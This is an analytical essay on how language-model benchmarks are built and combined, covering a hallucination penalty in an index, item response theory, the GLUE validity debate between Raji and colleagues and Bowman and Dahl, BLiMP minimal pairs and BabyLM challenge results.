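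That is a small penalty for a fault that could matter a great deal to some users. If two models each answer 500 of 1,000 factual questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 59% gives 295 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 10% gives 50. If they do equally well on everything else, their index scores differ by less than 2.5 points. A programmer whose code goes through automatic tests may think this about right, but a librarian would probably want a much larger difference.

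The component has also helped OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a weight of 5%, this drop added about two points, half of the four-point gain that Artificial Analysis reported between the two models in September. GPT-6.2 Astra then had a somewhat higher rate than GPT-6 Astra, on a revised set of questions, but still scored five points higher overall. A reader who saw only the totals would miss that GPT-6.2 Astra may guess more often than GPT-6 Astra.

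### One scale for changing tests

Together with version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale. A weighted average cannot easily do this once the tests change. Statisticians who design school examinations have a standard solution to the same problem, called item response theory, which one can apply to whole benchmarks as well as to single questions. It gives each model an ability θ, and each test a difficulty d and a steepness a, and predicts the score as

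1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. If a is 1 for every test, as we assume here for simplicity, and an old model scores 50% on an old test while a newer one scores 88%, the newer model's ability is about two units higher. The newer model scores only 27% on a new test, so that test's difficulty is about one unit above the model's ability. If the latest model scores 73% on the new test, its ability is about one unit above the test's difficulty. That puts it about four units above the old model, although the two have no test in common.

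This method needs some models scored on both tests, and it loses precision when a test is so easy or so hard that nearly all models score the same. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 29 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, fits that assumption badly. A statistical scale would still place it between those results, and its exact position would depend on how many tests of each kind were included.

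## Existing datasets or targeted tests: the critics and the builders

Combining scores better does not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues argue that no collection of datasets can measure language understanding in general. The title of their paper comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a monster from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

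### From available datasets to general understanding

Raji and colleagues would expect the builders of a benchmark meant to measure a general ability to derive its tasks from a theory of that ability. They might list the skills a reader needs, such as working out what a speaker implies, and find a test for each. GLUE's builders instead took datasets that researchers already found interesting. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience" and point out that GLUE's tasks do not explore pragmatics (how meaning depends on the situation and the speaker's intentions) or test negation properly. They make a similar complaint about ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words made for another purpose.

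Within each task, common kinds of item dominate a sampled test set, so a system can fail on a rare construction with almost no effect on its score. BERT, for example, failed on QQP's question pairs that use the same words in a different order, but the dataset has few such pairs.

Raji and colleagues conclude that a high average shows that a method works across the included tasks, not that it understands language in general. They still see some value in the average. A benchmark could in principle test whether a system can apply what it learned about English in one task to another, and they regard this as a potentially well-defined kind of generality.

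Their argument treats construct validity as a relation between a test and a claim. RoBERTa's accuracy of about 91% on QQP, for example, could support claims of very different strength:

- RoBERTa would label about nine in ten further question pairs from Quora correctly.
- RoBERTa can tell whether two questions mean the same.
- RoBERTa understands English.

Random sampling is enough to support the claim about Quora. The claim about meaning also requires evidence that the answers depend on what the questions mean, and RoBERTa's failures with active and passive sentences count against that claim. The claim about English would require showing that question pairs, perhaps together with GLUE's other tasks, cover what understanding English involves. Raji and colleagues mainly criticize this last inference, and nothing in the GLUE or SuperGLUE papers really supports it.

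They also object that GLUE mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. Someone who knows how "unless" works can apply that knowledge to any text, but a text may also require any number of facts about the world. As evidence, they quote the GLUE paper's description of its diagnostic examples, which cover both world knowledge and logical operators. This is an odd choice, because the diagnostic set separates the two by giving knowledge its own category. The objection applies much better to a scored task such as RTE, where a single accuracy figure covers both.

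### The 30 proposals and the footnote

Raji and colleagues say that GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals, which its builders collected through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered mainly by practical criteria. They appear to have confused GLUE with SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues describe a public call that drew about 30 proposals for SuperGLUE, and the phrase about licensing, formats and headroom that Raji and colleagues quote comes from the SuperGLUE paper. Neither the first draft of the GLUE paper nor its revision mentions a call for proposals.

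The mistake barely weakens the argument. Choosing among well-known datasets, as GLUE's builders did, is at least as convenient as asking for proposals. SuperGLUE's criteria also partly support the criticism. Only one of the six is about what a task tests, and none is about whether the chosen tasks together cover the skills that understanding requires.

In a footnote, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that GLUE is a notable exception among benchmarks because it includes a test suite of English constructions, the diagnostic set. They count this set among GLUE's component tests, although it does not affect the ranking. GLUE's builders had therefore already supplied the kind of test these critics recommend, but competitors had little reason to improve their scores on it.

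### Alternatives to a general benchmark

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks in a known setting, where one can check whether the test resembles the intended use. To study a system's broader abilities, they recommend other methods:

| Method | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Write items for each phenomenon | TSNLP, CheckList |
| Audit | Balance the test items across groups of people | Face analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women |
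| Error analysis | Look for patterns in a system's mistakes | A translation system often fails on negation |
| Counterfactual analysis | Change one thing in the input | Replace the mention of one social group with another |
| Ablation | Remove a component or part of the training data | Train without one kind of text |
| Analysis of other properties | Measure energy use, memory or stability | See how far a model changes when its training data change slightly |

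The translation example shows what an overall score can miss, since the usual automatic metrics for translation barely register a lost "not".

Raji and colleagues accept that these methods produce detailed results that are hard to compare quickly across systems. They see this as an advantage, because they want researchers to learn how a system's design affects what it can do without having to decide which system is best. They point out that the word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where a mark on a building recorded the position of the surveyor's instrument. Surveyors use such marks to map the land, not to rank people by how far they have travelled.

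However, Bowman and Dahl warn that without a trustworthy shared metric for quick comparisons, newcomers stay away and specialists can choose test conditions that hide a lack of progress. DARPA introduced common tests in the 1980s to solve much the same problem.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl's paper is in substance a reply to the one by Raji and colleagues, although it came out some months earlier and they quote it. Bowman had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE. He and Dahl accept that benchmarking in the field is "broken", but want to repair it with better datasets of the same general type, in which training and test items come from the same source. They set four criteria.

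The first is validity, meaning that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items have to cover the full range of language in the chosen kind of text, and a system must not be able to get close to human scores by exploiting artifacts. If a benchmark meets this standard, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text. A mere collection of a model's errors would not count as a reasonable test. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple check that would prove a benchmark valid.

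They also want reliable labels. They cite a study that found about 20% of examples across several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. Builders could discard these examples or ask systems to predict how annotators' answers would divide.

The third criterion is statistical power, meaning enough test items to detect a difference that matters. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. SuperGLUE's test sets for CB, COPA, MultiRC, WiC and WSC are smaller than that, with between 146 and 1,800 items. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% also removes one error in 20, but they say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. This looks too high. For an accuracy p and a difference d, the required number is roughly proportional to

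p(1 − p) / d².

This gives 1,600 for the first improvement and 19,600 for the second, about a twelvefold increase. By their estimate, a dataset of 500,000 items with ten labels each would still cost over $1 million.

Finally, a benchmark should not favour systems with harmful social biases. Text from the web or crowdworkers contains stereotypes, and a system can sometimes score higher by adopting them. No list of biases will suit every country and period, and Bowman and Dahl give caste as an example that American researchers could easily overlook. They therefore suggest adding separate tests for particular biases, which the organisers can change as norms change.

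### Items that experts write and items that models fail

One response to GLUE's faults would be to have linguists write the whole test. Bowman and Dahl approve of this for diagnosis and credit FraCaS and the Winograd schemas with defining new tasks. They object to it for a broad benchmark because researchers would then control the data on which the field judges their systems. The test's writers would favour the phenomena they already study, even without intending to, and other researchers would then set their priorities by those items. The list of phenomena could come from outside language processing, but Bowman and Dahl doubt that a thorough enough list exists for most tasks.

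This is a serious problem for the demand that tasks should follow from a theory. TSNLP, FraCaS and GLUE's diagnostic set all divide language up differently, and each division depends on its authors' judgement. A list of 33 phenomena also covers only part of language. Raji and colleagues can reply that people who write test suites need not claim to have covered everything.

Bowman and Dahl are more critical of adversarial filtering, in which builders keep only the items that an existing model gets wrong. The method guarantees a hard test, but it can reward systems that are "different without being better". Suppose models A and B each label 900 of 1,000 items correctly and have only ten errors in common. If a tester keeps the 100 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B scores 90%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. A developer could exploit this by pretraining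 a new model on text that A's developers did not use, so that it makes different mistakes. The filter can also remove whole kinds of item that A handles well, so the test would not detect a later model's errors on them.

SuperGLUE is open to a milder form of this objection, because its builders chose datasets on which BERT did badly. A later model could therefore have scored higher than BERT partly because it had different weaknesses, although the builders kept the items that BERT got right.

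Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing, but by this they mean looking for two nearly identical items of which a system gets one right and the other wrong, to find the limits of what it can do. Bowman and Dahl's objection does not apply to this use, since nobody ranks systems by the result. Bowman and Dahl would even welcome occasional contests to find errors in several systems, provided an ordinary benchmark continues alongside them.

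### Where the critics and the builders agree

The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Raji and colleagues thank Bowman and Julian Michael, another of GLUE's builders, for comments on their drafts, while Bowman and Dahl thank Emily Bender, one of the critics. Both papers cite CheckList, and both groups want benchmarks for specific tasks. Bowman and Dahl's goal is reliable understanding of everyday text within a particular task, topic and variety of language, which is much narrower than the "general language understanding" in GLUE's name.

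They also agree that sampling from natural text is not enough. Bowman and Dahl say it does nothing to separate skill with language from knowledge of facts, which can dominate the score. The critics make nearly the same complaint about GLUE. As a partial remedy, Bowman and Dahl suggest letting experts add items to a crowdsourced test to fill gaps and counteract artifacts.

Their proposal for social bias goes further towards targeted tests. Experts would write a set of tests, each for one kind of bias, and developers would have to run every system on them as well as on the main test. SuperGLUE already required this for Winogender, its test of gender bias, but Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the Winogender score. They therefore consider a stricter rule, under which the website would return only a combined main and bias score. Targeted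 tests would then count towards the score that competitors try to raise, whereas GLUE's builders kept their diagnostic set out of that score.

The critics and the builders still disagree about how to close the gap between what a benchmark tests and what people claim it shows. Raji and colleagues would mostly narrow the claims, because they think adding datasets cannot make a benchmark general. Bowman and Dahl would mostly improve the tests, since researchers can only evaluate systems on concrete data. The critics are right that an average over eight or nine tasks cannot establish "general language understanding". Their argument is much weaker against well-made benchmarks for particular tasks, which they themselves support.

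### Expert-written datasets inside GLUE and SuperGLUE

Existing datasets and targeted tests also overlap, because experts had written CoLA's sentences, COPA's questions and the Winograd schemas before GLUE and SuperGLUE adopted them.

CoLA shows what can be lost when linguists' examples become a benchmark task. Linguists usually print a correct sentence next to an incorrect one to show the effect of a single change. In GLUE, CoLA is a list of separate sentences, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and a system receives one Matthews correlation for all of them. Wang and colleagues even combined CoLA's two test sections, one drawn from the same sources as the training data and the other from different sources. An overall score of 60 does not show whether a system has trouble with agreement or with word order.

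To be informative, a test suite therefore needs to keep matched items together, name the phenomenon in each item and report results by phenomenon, more than it needs expert authors. Researchers wrote COPA's choices, but those choices still contained clues to the answer, and the Winograd schemas lost part of their control when GLUE scored each candidate separately. A benchmark's builders could do these three things with existing data if the original authors had recorded the necessary information.

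### BLiMP's minimal pairs

Alex Warstadt, who led the work on CoLA, also led the work on BLiMP (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), which keeps its pairs together. Each item is a minimal pair of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A pair of this kind would be:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

A language model does not have to label either sentence. The tester calculates how probable the model finds each, and counts the item as correct if the acceptable sentence is more probable. For a model that reads from left to right, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

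P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

In the example, the two sentences are identical up to "cabinet". If the model gives "are" a probability of 6% and "is" 9%, and gives the remaining words the same probabilities in both sentences, it gets the item wrong, perhaps because it has made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Random guessing would get 50% of items right on average.

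*Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) counts 12 areas of grammar in BLiMP. The test needs no fine-tuning, so a model cannot pick up artifacts from labelled examples as models did on MNLI. But BLiMP mostly tests whether a model prefers correct English, so a model could choose "are" with "keys" every time and still have learned nothing about what keys are for.

### The BabyLM challenge

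BabyLM is a yearly competition for language models trained on about as many words as a child hears. It scores the same models on both BLiMP and tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, so the two kinds of test can be compared directly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first edition, held in 2023. Linzen, who in 2020 had asked for limits on pretraining text, was one of the organisers. Competitors could train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A third track, Loose, allowed 100 million words plus other material such as images or music.

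BLiMP and a supplement to it counted for 50% of the total score, ten GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks for 30%, and a test called MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) for 20%. The supplement has pairs about dialogue and questions. For example, the reply to a question that begins "Can I" should begin with "You".

MSGS tests which of two rules a model follows when its fine-tuning examples fit both. For example, "The big dog barked" might be labeled as one class and "A dog barked" as the other, so the label could depend on the adjective or on the word "the". The test includes "A big dog barked", which the two rules classify differently. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

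The organisers removed test items that contained words missing or very rare in the smaller training text, so the GLUE figures cannot be compared with those on GLUE's own leaderboard. They had also hoped to use the GLUE tasks without fine-tuning, but without it their baseline models did no better than chance. The table shows the three best systems in each track and, where available, the best baseline.

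| Track | System | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE and SuperGLUE | MSGS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | ELC-BERT | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Strict | BootBERT | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Strict | McGill-BERT | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Strict | Baseline | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Strict-Small | ELC-BERT | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
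| Strict-Small | MLSM | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strict-Small | McGill-BERT | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Strict-Small | Baseline | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Loose | Contextualizer | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Loose | McGill-BERT | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Loose | BabyStories | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

BLiMP and the GLUE tasks rank these systems in the same order within each track, agreeing on all 15 pairs of systems from the same track. BLiMP and its own supplement agree on only ten. McGill-BERT's five figures in the Strict-Small track are identical to the Strict baseline's, which may be a copying error. Without that row, BLiMP and the supplement agree on nine of the remaining 12 pairs, while BLiMP and GLUE agree on all 12. Evidently, the rankings from two test suites built on the same principle can differ more than those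 from a test suite and a collection of existing datasets.

The systems are mostly those with the highest totals, so they are not a random sample. The agreement also does not hold for two much larger models that the organisers tested for comparison. Llama 2, a model from Meta, scored 0.84 on BLiMP and 0.84 on the GLUE tasks, while the fully trained RoBERTa-base scored 0.87 and 0.79. The difference in method did not favour Llama 2, which had only a few examples in its instructions for the GLUE tasks, whereas RoBERTa was fine-tuned.

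BootBERT came within a point of RoBERTa on BLiMP and matched it on the GLUE tasks. Linzen estimated that RoBERTa was trained on about 280 times as much text. Removing items with rare words probably helped BootBERT, but neither test showed much benefit from the additional training text.

### Tests announced at the last minute

BootBERT beat ELC-BERT on both BLiMP and the GLUE tasks, but ELC-BERT won the Strict track. Its four-point lead came almost entirely from MSGS, which contributed 0.2 × (0.47 − 0.28), or 3.8 points. The organisers had announced MSGS and the supplement only two weeks before the deadline for results, to keep competitors from fitting their systems too closely to the tests they already knew. Warstadt and colleagues say that the winners stayed the same under a wide range of weights, but in this track ELC-BERT wins only if MSGS has a noticeable weight.

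Competitors can train for a targeted test just as they can for a dataset. One team raised its scores on particular BLiMP tasks by more often hiding words relevant to the constructions those tasks test during pretraining. This may have taught the model some grammar, but it also makes the BLiMP score less representative of what the model knows. Keeping some tests secret protects against this, whether the items come from experts or from an existing dataset.

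Warstadt and colleagues still consider BLiMP good evidence of grammatical knowledge, because linguists use the same kind of contrast to study what people know. The best system scored about 3% below people on BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues are more cautious about the GLUE results, because fine-tuning gave the models additional training data.

### Later editions

Results from 2024 were consistent with those from 2023. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the systems with the best BLiMP scores also tended to do comparatively well on other tasks. The GPT-BERT system led on BLiMP in both text-only tracks. The breakdown of the supplement was more informative than this ranking. It showed that most models were easily misled by wrong answers that fitted the nearby words but not the question, such as a thing in answer to "who".

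In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe new tests of how closely models resemble people. One checks whether the words to which a model assigns low probability are also those that people read slowly. Another compares the order in which models and children learn words. The organisers again looked for a way to avoid fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks, partly because it takes so much computing, and again found that models trained on so little text could not do the tasks from instructions.

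*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the 2025 challenge had separate rankings for language processing tasks and for likeness to people. The split reflects a difference seen in the 2023 edition, when one team found that higher benchmark scores did not go with better predictions of human reading. It does not separate BLiMP from GLUE, since both were part of the older set of tests. The paper also treats the BLiMP supplement as secondary because its results seem noisier than BLiMP's. Noise could explain some of the disagreement between the supplement and BLiMP in 2023.

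The fourth edition, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), still uses both kinds of test. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists seven fine-tuning tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, three fewer than in 2023, with CoLA, SST-2 and QNLI removed. There are now six tests without fine-tuning, including BLiMP and its supplement. Neither this list nor the 2025 split provides a new comparison of how BLiMP and GLUE rank the same entries.

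### When the two kinds of test disagree

The first draft of the GLUE paper contains an earlier comparison with a different result. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on both the scored tasks and the diagnostic set. Of the 36 pairs of models, the two tests put 24 in the same order and 11 in the opposite order, with one tie on the diagnostic set. A model with attention came fifth on the scored tasks but first on the diagnostic set, with 27 points out of 100. GenSen, the pretrained sentence encoder that led on the scored tasks, got 20 points on the diagnostic set.

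One likely reason is that the GLUE models' scores were much closer together. Eight of the nine had averages between 55.3 and 59.2, while BLiMP scores within a single BabyLM track differed by as much as 17 points. When one system is much better than another, most sensible tests will rank it higher, and GLUE may then work as well as BLiMP for choosing between them. When the scores are close, the ranking depends more on chance and on which skills the test includes.

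But Raji and colleagues' case for test suites does not depend on the suites ranking models differently. Even if BLiMP put every BabyLM entry in the same order as GLUE, a developer could still learn from BLiMP, but not from GLUE's average, which constructions a model gets wrong.
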